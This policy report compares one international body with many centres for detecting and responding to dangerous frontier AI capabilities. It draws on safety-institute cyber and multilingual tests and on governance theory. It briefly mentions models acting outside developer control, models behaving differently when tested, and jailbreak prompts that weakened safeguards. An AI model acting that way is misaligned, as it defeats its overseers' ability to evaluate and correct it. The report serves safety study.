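# One International Body or Many Centres: Detecting and Responding to Dangerous Frontier AI Capabilities

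## What has to be detected, and how to judge a system for detecting it

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Some have dangerous capabilities, meaning they could cause severe harm by finding and using flaws in software, helping someone make a biological weapon, or acting outside their developer's control. Companies, government testing institutes and regulators in several countries share the work of detecting and responding to such capabilities, with no single body in charge. Some people want to create one, while others would rather strengthen the many bodies that exist. The two most important measures for comparing these arrangements are how much of the danger they can detect and how long they take to respond.

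Suppose a company has just trained a model that can break into corporate networks without human help. Outsiders can't test the model because they don't have access to it. The staff may discover the ability within days, or they may not think to look. They may use the model for their own work for weeks before any customer does. A hospital with a weak network has no way of learning that it is now at greater risk. The example is plausible, given that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had yet built in December 2026, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

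### Capabilities, tests and releases

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, defines the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed amount of computing power. The list of models to monitor therefore changes with each release, and it can include specialised models.

Developers and governments look for dangerous capabilities with evaluations, which are tests designed to show what a model can or will do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of hacking test used by AISI, a safety institute (a government body that evaluates advanced models). One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those for a technically trained beginner to those for specialists with ten or more years of experience. The model gets five attempts at each. The other is the cyber range, a simulated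 network that the model must attack from first entry to final goal. A range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. AISI's ranges lack active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that the model could get into a well-defended company. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly or giving it poor tools. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates the open models it tested.

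A test result should lead to action. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all published safety frameworks along these lines. The level should be fixed before testing because a developer who waits for the result will judge it while also considering the cost of delaying a launch.

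The timing of a test matters as much as its content. Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases a model to customers, but it may come after internal deployment, when the developer starts using the model inside the company. A model that writes code or runs experiments for the developer can do damage during that internal use.

Developers release models in two main ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters (the "weights") and sells access, so it can monitor use, ban users, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Openness has advantages. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, that the provider cannot change the model they are using, and that some safety research needs the weights. But the developer permanently loses the controls it has over a closed model. Users can remove safeguards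 and keep running copies on private machines that nobody monitors.

Capabilities also differ from incidents. A serious incident is an event that a law or agreement requires a developer to report, and definitions differ between rules. The World Internet Conference's definition of an AI incident requires a consequence such as injury, property loss or disruption to infrastructure. A model that could break into a hospital's network but has not done so falls outside such a definition, so a system built only on incident reports would not detect this capability until the model had caused harm.

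### Five stages from danger to action

The work has five stages. Detecting means getting the first sign that a model has a dangerous capability or has used one. Notifying means passing that sign to people who can do something about it. Assessing means establishing how serious the danger is, deciding means choosing a response, and acting means carrying it out until it has an effect. Several parties could take on each stage, and they have different strengths.

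| Stage | Developer | Outside evaluator | Victim | National institute | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Can test during training and watch internal use | Can test with the developer's permission, or once a model is public | Notices an attack, often without knowing its cause | Can test before release by agreement or law, and public models without either | Sees what others send it, unless states grant it access |
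| Notify | Can tell governments, rivals and customers | Can tell the developer, and others if its contract allows | Can tell police, the developer or the public | Can tell its own government and foreign institutes | Can alert all its members at once |
| Assess | Knows the model best, and has a stake in the answer | More independent, often with less access | Can measure the damage | May have secret intelligence about attackers | Can apply one standard to every model |
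| Decide | Can delay, restrict or cancel a release | Has no authority | Has no authority over the model | Usually advises a regulator or minister | Only as far as states have given it power |
| Act | Can add safeguards, or withdraw a closed model | Can help to find and fix flaws | Can repair and defend its own systems | Can issue warnings and technical advice | Can coordinate, but needs governments to enforce |

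A developer can go through all five stages alone. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI said that it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This is probably the quickest route, and once a model's weights are published, nobody can change every copy. However, outsiders have to rely on the company's claims until they can test the model themselves.

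Governments are better prepared to monitor signs of risk than to report or respond to them. The World Internet Conference scored 24 countries on public evidence available by the end of August 2026. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring signs of risk. Only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, seven for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises, and five for controlling how developers deploy models. Because the scores rely on public evidence, they would underrate a country with a good secret channel to its allies and overrate one with an untested plan. Even so, the gap is large, and it suggests that warnings may often fail to reach anyone who can use them.

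### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant models, developers, places and kinds of danger that an arrangement can see. It has four dimensions.

The first question in judging a detection system is which developers it covers, since a scheme can cover only some companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. At that point, the framework reportedly did not extend to open models.

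Countries matter because a government's legal reach usually stops at its border, though its testers can go further. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a Chinese model by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US standards agency. The two institutes published their preliminary results in July 2026, before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights at the end of that month. They could test the model because they had access to it, which they would not have to a model that a foreign company uses only internally.

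Each kind of danger needs its own tests, because a model's skill in one area is little guide to its skill in another. AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. An institute with excellent cyber ranges but no biologists has a gap in its testing for biological dangers that readers can't see from its published scores.

The last dimension is the phase of a model's life: training, internal use, release, and the time after release, when users modify the model or connect it to new tools. Most public assessments of open-weight models begin at release.

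Gaps in coverage compound across dimensions. Suppose an institute can test four fifths of the leading models, for half of the serious kinds of danger, in half of the phases. If the gaps are unrelated, it covers 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or a fifth of what it needs to. Real gaps tend to cluster, and where they fall can matter more than how large they are. For example, missing the most capable developer is worse than missing several less capable ones.

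### Latency

Latency is the time from the first appearance of a danger to effective action against it. It is the sum of the times that the five stages take:

*Latency = time to detect + time to notify + time to assess + time to decide + time to act*

The count starts when the model first has the ability, which may be long before anyone notices and is hard to date even in hindsight. The count ends only when the action works, so publishing a remedy is not enough. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that an open-weight model could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks before the fixes had reached users.

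Dates for a whole sequence are rare, but part of one is public. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Those 22 days don't include the time when only Z.ai had the model, or the time taken by any decision and action that followed the assessment. Because the stages add up, speeding up one helps little when another takes most of the time, as when a laboratory tests a model in three weeks but a committee needs a year to decide.

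### A scale from many centres to one

In a polycentric regime, several independent centres of authority watch, decide and act, with some coordination among them. In a centralised regime, one international body collects the information, judges it, and makes or triggers the decisions. Regimes can also fall between these two extremes. Two institutes that run a joint test are slightly more centralised than two that work separately, and a body that pools everyone's findings but cannot give orders is more centralised still.

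Detection, assessment and enforcement (deciding and acting with legal force) can each be centralised to a different degree. For example, hundreds of companies, researchers and victims could detect dangerous capabilities and report them to one international laboratory, which would assess the danger and leave enforcement to national governments. Or national institutes could do all the testing, while only a treaty body had the power to order a halt. An argument for centralising one function therefore does not by itself justify centralising the others.

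The assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is an example of polycentric detection. CAISI published its findings on September 17. Twelve days later Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published an analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In late October the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the strongest result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On October 30 Japan's institute reported that it had measured the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

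Four organisations with different interests all treated the model as a serious cyber matter, and their agreement is harder to dismiss than a single verdict. Each extra tester adds less if they all miss the same things. But the World Internet Conference notes that one model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks, and a minister with four reports in four formats has to work out whether they agree. The American and Japanese findings came six weeks apart, and by then even a central authority could not have recalled the weights.

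### Why delay costs more in AI

In some fields, late detection is still useful. A state that wants to enrich uranium, for example, has to build plants, which takes years and is hard to hide completely. In AI, however, a capability that appears at one company usually appears at others within months, and some of those companies publish their models' weights. AISI calls this interval preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

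Several groups have estimated this lag.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
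| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists its figures by date in *Open-weight models*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest. The CAISI lags follow from the release dates of the closed models that CAISI judged comparable, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

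The 2026 estimates for hacking all put open models between four and seven months behind the frontier, but they agree on little else. CAISI's comparison puts open models closer to the frontier in cyber than in general capability, while Epoch AI's does the opposite. Part of the disagreement is about method. One method measures the age of the closed model that a new open model matches. Another, used in the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models*, counts the months until any open model reached each level of performance. The second method produced a gap of about ten months for one data point, although the open model that closed the gap was less than ten months behind when it came out.

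The lag also differs from model to model. Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in the joint British and American test, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. An average lag over past releases may also not hold after a sudden jump in capability. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match it as quickly as they had matched earlier advances. None of the cyber figures measures capabilities relevant to biological weapons.

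Ordinary administrative delays could take up a large share of this window. If assessing a closed model took the 22 days that CAISI needed for GLM-5.2, that stage alone would use between a tenth and a fifth of the time available. If a regulator needed six months to decide, an open-weight equivalent could already be in circulation by then.

The public lag leaves out the months before a closed model's release. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of how Chinese laboratories keep pace, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot do, but take months to release them while the Chinese companies keep improving theirs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reported that some US laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. If a developer holds a model back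 out of caution for three months and an open-weight equivalent follows five months after release, a government that learns of the capability when training ends has eight months to prepare. A government that learns of it only at release has five months, so the delay gives it no extra time.

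## The arguments for one body and for many

Open-weight models catch up with the frontier within months, so there is little time to find a dangerous capability and act on it. Political scientists debated whether one authority or several would work better for American cities in the 1950s and for climate treaties half a century later. Most of the arguments on the same question about AI come from those debates.

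### Ostrom's case for many centres

In the 1950s many scholars saw the overlapping local governments of American and European cities as chaos. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren proposed a more favourable term, "polycentric", but argued that independent centres form a system only to the extent that they take each other into account, make agreements, or use some central mechanism to settle conflicts. A dozen AI safety institutes that never read each other's reports would not meet this condition, though they could if they had a common arbiter.

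Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, gathered much of the evidence. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she recalled comparing police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. She and her colleagues never found a large department that gave citizens better direct services than smaller ones in the same area. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, they rarely found two departments duplicating a service for the same people.

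These results apply only partly to AI. A national institute does not know a model that a company trained abroad the way a small police department knows its neighbourhood. Testing also needs scarce specialists and computing power, which favours larger units. Ostrom found that good city government included large units as well as small and medium ones.

Ostrom mainly argued against the theory that people will not contribute to a shared benefit unless an outside authority makes them. Many small and medium-sized groups that share a resource do cooperate if their members know who else is involved and trust that most others are complying. As she argued in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, a global policy alone is unlikely to create enough of that trust. Frontier AI has few leading developers, which should make cooperation easier. But they are competitors, and outsiders can't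 easily see whether a company is keeping its promises about internal deployment.

Critics of the polycentric approach to climate change raise five problems, all of which Ostrom took seriously. One is leakage, when a strict rule in one place moves the harmful activity to another, as a developer might move an AI release to a more permissive country. Ostrom suggests that carefully monitored commitments can prevent some of it. Another problem is inconsistent policies, which make it expensive to sell one product in several regions. Ostrom does not answer this directly, although she counts the chance to compare policies tried in different places as a general advantage of polycentric systems.

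Certification can also be poor, and firms can game the rules. Ostrom cited a study of 93 carbon-reduction projects in which most of the consultants checking them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case. Some manufacturers apparently made a polluting gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it. Both examples are warnings for anyone planning a market in AI evaluations, but they come from the Clean Development Mechanism, which governments created under the Kyoto treaty, so they count against central schemes too. The fifth problem is free riding, in which some parties benefit without contributing. Ostrom expected it to continue even under a treaty. She still wanted a climate treaty, but she opposed doing nothing while waiting for one.

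### Why states build several institutions

In international relations, a regime is a set of rules and expectations that governments share on some issue. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), a Harvard Project on Climate Agreements paper, Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate governance as a "regime complex", a loosely coupled set of specific regimes, rather than a single regime. They thought this arrangement was likely to last because the problems differ too much for one institution, a comprehensive deal takes more bargaining than many governments think it is worth, and people who have invested in an existing institution resist changing it.

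A regime complex can adapt more easily than a single regime, but Keohane and Victor warned that it can also produce chaos, extra veto points and gridlock. They proposed judging a regime complex by its coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy (whether the rules are clear enough to plan around), sustainability and epistemic quality (whether the rules fit the science and can change with it). The climate arrangements of 2010 ranked low on all six. Speed is an obvious omission from the list when it is applied to AI.

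In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick predicted the same outcome for AI and largely welcomed it. Separate institutions can work on scientific assessment, standards, access and security at the same time. Each can choose the members that suit its task, including companies, and can start without a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, cites the essay as an example of a wider view that strengthening existing bodies is more realistic than founding new ones, although Klein and Patrick leave room for new institutions.

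Klein and Patrick also warned that, without a coordinator, the institutions may leave gaps and duplicate each other's work, so countries should negotiate shared principles early. They warned too that dissatisfied states may set up rival bodies or turn to whichever body favours them most. Wider participation can reduce this risk, and Klein and Patrick praised Britain for inviting China to its AI summit in 2023.

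Shared principles look like a weak remedy for gaps, because they do not settle who tests which model. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new international AI body, cites a 2025 analysis of more than a hundred AI institutions. The analysis found that they were concentrated in Europe and differed little in function, so the division of labour that is supposed to justify a regime complex had hardly appeared.

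*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises a more basic objection to a regime complex, which presupposes several institutions working on one shared problem. That describes commercial AI well enough, but in the most advanced AI, rival states are pursuing incompatible security aims. If that is right, those states would be unlikely to hand authority to a common body either, so the objection weakens the case for one centre at least as much.

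Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, makes a related criticism of Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who has applied regime-complex theory to AI. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States control markets, infrastructure and key inputs, but may have little reason to use that power for a common purpose. Participation in international AI initiatives is also very uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

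### What one body would gain and lose

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of trade, environmental and health bodies and found two arguments for centralisation. The first is that a central body can have real power. Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). No comparable authority existed for the environment, and the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of gases that turned out to contribute strongly to global warming. The second is that one body is cheaper than many, since states pay for fewer secretariats and don't compete for the same machine-learning experts. One reply to the first argument is that the WTO had American support from the start and may only have formalised existing power. A new AI body without such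 support would not become powerful just by being central.

The slowness of international negotiation is an argument against centralisation, but mainly against founding a central body in the middle of a crisis rather than earlier. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. All of these are too slow for a capability that could spread within months. But they measure how long states take to agree on rules, and a body that already has standing powers might use them within days.

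A single body also gives lobbyists one place to go. Cihon and colleagues point to accusations that companies had undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having many bodies is only a partial defence, because large companies, unlike small charities, can send people to every meeting.

Another argument against a single body is that it could be brittle. The International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules, and the public failure of a flagship AI body could discredit better proposals that came later. Cihon and colleagues argue that a decentralised system fails to the same degree only if all its parts fail at once. That is true of tasks that any one member can do for the rest, such as noticing a danger, but not of tasks that every member has to carry out. To make a central body less brittle, they propose rules that expire,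 periodic renegotiation, and modules that states can add later.

Membership involves a trade-off between how many countries join and how much they commit to. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A strict AI body might likewise lose the countries where the frontier developers are, while a lenient one might keep them but achieve little. Two possible solutions are a smaller group with enough of the important countries to be effective, or several separate agreements from which powerful states can choose.

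Forum shopping, or moving an issue to whichever institution suits one's aims, can help or harm. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and won a ban elsewhere. Separate arrangements can eventually be brought together, but this can take decades, as it did for the scattered trade agreements that merged into the WTO. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and advised monitoring whether existing institutions contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps.

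Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, add an argument about accountability, in the form of a game. Members of a group share a fixed cost, and the centre can exploit a member, who may notice and leave. In a group of five sharing a cost of 100, one departure raises everyone else's share, including the centre's, from 20 to 25. In a group of fifty it rises from 2 to about 2.04, so the centre hardly cares. The threat of leaving restrains the centre only while the group's size *m* satisfies

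*m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [d(1 − δᴸ)]*

Here *κ* is the shared cost, *d* is what the centre gains per round from exploiting one member, *α* is the chance that the member notices and leaves, *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round, and *L* is the number of rounds for which members are locked in. With *κ* = 100, *d* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9, the largest accountable group has 21 members if they can leave after one round, but only 9 if they must stay for five.

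A treaty that is hard to leave would therefore need some other check on the centre, and the paper lists audits, legal sanctions and collective exit. Members are also equal in the game. In an AI body, only the smaller members would lose leverage as the body grew, because the departure of the United States or China would still remove many of the leading developers.

### Plans filed in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety frameworks focus mostly on prevention and give little guidance on what cloud providers, power companies, regulators and rival laboratories should do together when prevention fails. In a crisis, these parties would be having the important conversations for the first time.

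Mengesha calls global coordination "unrealistic under current conditions". It would require shared threat models, uniform standards and binding enforcement, but states distrust each other, have different information and have regulators with different priorities. Mengesha's alternative is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel, and each relevant organisation would file a plan for them in advance. The plan would state the threshold for action, the action and the resources set aside for it. Reviewers would compare the plans and look for gaps. An organisation might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its threshold was met.

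The registry would mainly shorten the deciding stage, because organisations would have made part of the decision beforehand. It would do little for detection. It is also partly centralised, since one authority sees all the plans in its area but the power to act stays with whoever already held it.

One objection is that a registry covering one country, or a few allies, would be irrelevant to everyone else's models. Mengesha replies that lasting regimes often start locally and spread as trust grows, so early schemes need compatible procedures rather than identical ones. A second objection is that nobody could force participants to keep their word. Mengesha replies that an imperfect scheme now is better than a perfect one later, citing the International Health Regulations, the global rules on reporting outbreaks, whose practical capacity has lagged behind their formal commitments. This reply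 is in tension with Cihon and colleagues' warning that early mistakes can become permanent, although a registry would be easier to abandon than a treaty organisation. Participants may also refuse to reveal sensitive plans, so the proposal offers different levels of access.

Mengesha describes several weaknesses in the proposal. The scenarios may be the wrong ones, companies may file plans that they can't or won't carry out, and having a plan on file may make everyone overconfident. Companies could also lobby the panel to leave out awkward scenarios.

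### When one detection is enough

Some of these disputes become clearer with a little arithmetic. Suppose that *n* testers examine a model with a dangerous capability, and that tester *i* detects it with probability *pᵢ*. If their results are independent, then

*chance that at least one detects it = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

In a hypothetical comparison, a well-funded single body detects 80 per cent of dangerous models, while three weaker testers each detect 60 per cent. Every tester raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless models.

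| Arrangement | Calculation for detection | Dangerous models detected | False alarms on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | Assumed | 0.80 | 5% |
| Three independent testers, any one is enough | 1 − 0.4³ | 0.936 | 14% |
| The same, but all three share a blind spot covering 30% of cases | 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.6/0.7)³] | 0.70 | 14% |
| Three independent testers, each finding passed on half the time | 1 − 0.7³ | 0.66 | 7% |
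| Three independent testers, two must agree | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ | 0.65 | 0.7% |

Three mediocre testers easily beat one good one if they are independent and share all their findings. In the blind-spot case, each tester still detects 60 per cent overall, but together they detect nearly everything outside the blind spot and nothing inside it. Adding more testers could not raise the total above 70 per cent. The advantage over the single body disappears once the blind spot covers 18 or 19 per cent of cases, or if testers pass on fewer than about 69 per cent of their findings. Shared blind spots are plausible in AI because several institutes may use the same public benchmarks or depend on the same company for access.

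Letting any one tester raise an alarm leads to more false alarms. If 5 in 100 models were dangerous, about three quarters of the independent network's alarms would be false, compared with just over half of the single body's. Requiring two testers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the network then misses more than a third of the dangerous models.

All of these probabilities are invented, and the comparison favours the single body by assuming that it tests better and acts on everything it finds. But a central body could also employ three separate teams with different methods, which would provide much of the benefit of independence without sharing across borders. The comparison treats all dangers as equally serious and ignores the cost of testing. It also assumes that testers have access, that developers hide nothing, and that the AI model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere.

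### When everyone has to act

Containment differs from detection because several jurisdictions may all have to act. If five must restrict a model, and each does so with an independent probability of 0.9, the chance that all five act is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. To reach 0.9 overall, each would have to be about 98 per cent reliable. Independence is a disadvantage here, because if all five followed one decision that had a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance of containment would also be 0.9. This is a case for keeping testers independent but coordinating the response, provided that states would follow the common decision.

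Economists have studied this contrast through public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of everyone's contributions. Only the largest contribution counts for a best-shot good, while the smallest determines what everybody gets from a weakest-link good. The economist Scott Barrett gives examples in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. One country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of everyone, but eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, including Somalia, which had the last endemic case in 1977.

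Detecting a dangerous capability is close to a best-shot good, since one convincing finding can serve the whole world. Containing it is closer to a weakest-link good, because a developer can publish the weights if even one jurisdiction permits it.

The theory does not clearly show that detection will take care of itself or that containment needs an authority. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide best-shot goods more severely than ordinary ones, and weakest-link goods less severely. People can hope that someone else will make the best effort, but they cannot leave the work to others when the worst effort decides the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments. Barrett is more optimistic about best-shot goods, at least when the threat is as clear as an asteroid. Anomaly (2009),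 reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, agreed that a single country could gain enough to pay for such a good alone, but noted that leaders would still rather that another capable country paid.

For AI testing, this suggests that rich countries will look for the dangers that worry them most and may neglect others, so a common fund could be useful even if detection stays decentralised. The comforting result about weakest-link goods is harder to apply, because it assumes that everyone wants the good and loses by holding back. A country that hosts a permissive developer may gain business from being the exception, and its government may not believe in the danger. Countries must also be able to do their part, not just willing. Barrett doubted, for example, that the eradication of smallpox could be repeated after Somalia's government had collapsed.

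Containment is not always a pure weakest-link problem either. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two types as the extremes of a range, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between. If four of five jurisdictions restrict access to a closed model, they may still reduce the number of people who can misuse it. This benefit is much smaller once a developer has published the weights.

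### Adding up the delay

The same contrast applies to time. In a network, the warning can come from whichever tester is quickest, but the response is complete only when the last party whose help is essential has acted:

*network latency = fastest detector's time + sharing time + slowest necessary actor's time*

An actor's response time here includes assessing the warning and deciding what to do. Suppose that three institutes would need 20, 35 and 50 days to detect a capability, that sharing the warning takes 10 days, and that three governments, which must all respond, would need 15, 30 and 120 days. The full process would take 20 + 10 + 120 = 150 days. Adding a fourth institute that could detect the capability in 10 days would save only 10 days, while getting the slowest government to respond in 60 days would save 60. If governments insist on confirmation from a second institute before they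 start, waiting for the second-fastest institute adds 15 days.

The choice between one body and many depends largely on who must act to contain a dangerous capability. For a closed model, that may be only the developer, who can withdraw it. Once a model's weights are public, everyone with a system to defend must act, and the slowest may be a hospital that takes a year to install an update.

The formula assumes that every actor receives the warning at the same time, believes it, and starts work immediately, without waiting to see what the others do. It also assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends, but a government with an existing plan could prepare while testing continued.

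A single body with its own testers and the power to give binding orders might take 35 days to detect the capability and 45 to decide, or 80 in all. That is much faster than the network, but only if governments carry out its orders immediately. If the slowest government still needs 120 days to do so, the total is 200 days, 50 more than the network needed.

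## The international network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes design tests together and compare results, but each answers to its own government. The network is the closest existing example of a polycentric regime for detecting dangerous capabilities, although its joint work has focused far more on how to test models than on which models are dangerous.

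### Origins and limits

Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, TIME reported. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced a network of such institutes at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany signed the network's founding statement but were not among its members when the United States confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would be the final one for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

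The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany therefore take part only through the EU, while France also has its own seat. China attended the 2023 summit, but Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* notes that it is not a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations in its mission statement when they first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. Members share testing methods, code, records of test runs and knowledge of languages. They also run tests on Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which are free software platforms. Pairs of members sometimes share more. For example, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to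 them and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

The network has no legal powers. Its main publications of 2026 give advice on running tests, but they don't give members a right of access to models or require them to warn one another about dangerous ones. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what information evaluators should share as an open question for the members. An institute that finds a dangerous capability can choose to tell the other nine members or only its own government.

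### One model, three sets of scores

The first joint test showed how much institutes can differ when testing the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They published the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They wanted to practise testing together, so they chose public tests not directly related to dangerous capabilities. One was a set of school maths problems. Another used questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer, to check whether the model would invent one.

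| Institute | Maths problems solved | Reading score (F1) | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it includes).

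The large gap in maths came from differences in software. The three teams compared their code and transcripts and found that they had extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points once the teams had fixed these differences.

The gap in reading scores came from deliberate choices. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining the prompt, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. All three scores were valid, but the British and Singaporean scores show what the model does with a simple prompt, while the American score is closer to the best it can do.

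The same spread in a test of dangerous capabilities could lead governments to act differently. If the three had agreed to restrict any model that scored 80 per cent, only the United States would have restricted this one. The highest score is probably the most relevant to misuse, since attackers will refine their prompts too.

### Ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's second joint test, which Singapore led in early 2025. Every member except the United States took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts from roughly 700 English ones. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring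 its safeguards.

Human graders judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's, averaged across the languages. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English level. They were weakest against jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these. However, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some of the other languages.

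The institutes also tried using a third AI model as a grader. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then harmful information, which the AI grader accepted because of the warning.

Local knowledge helped in ways that a central laboratory might have missed. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It also found that a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test of whether a model would help violate copyright, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

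### Agents

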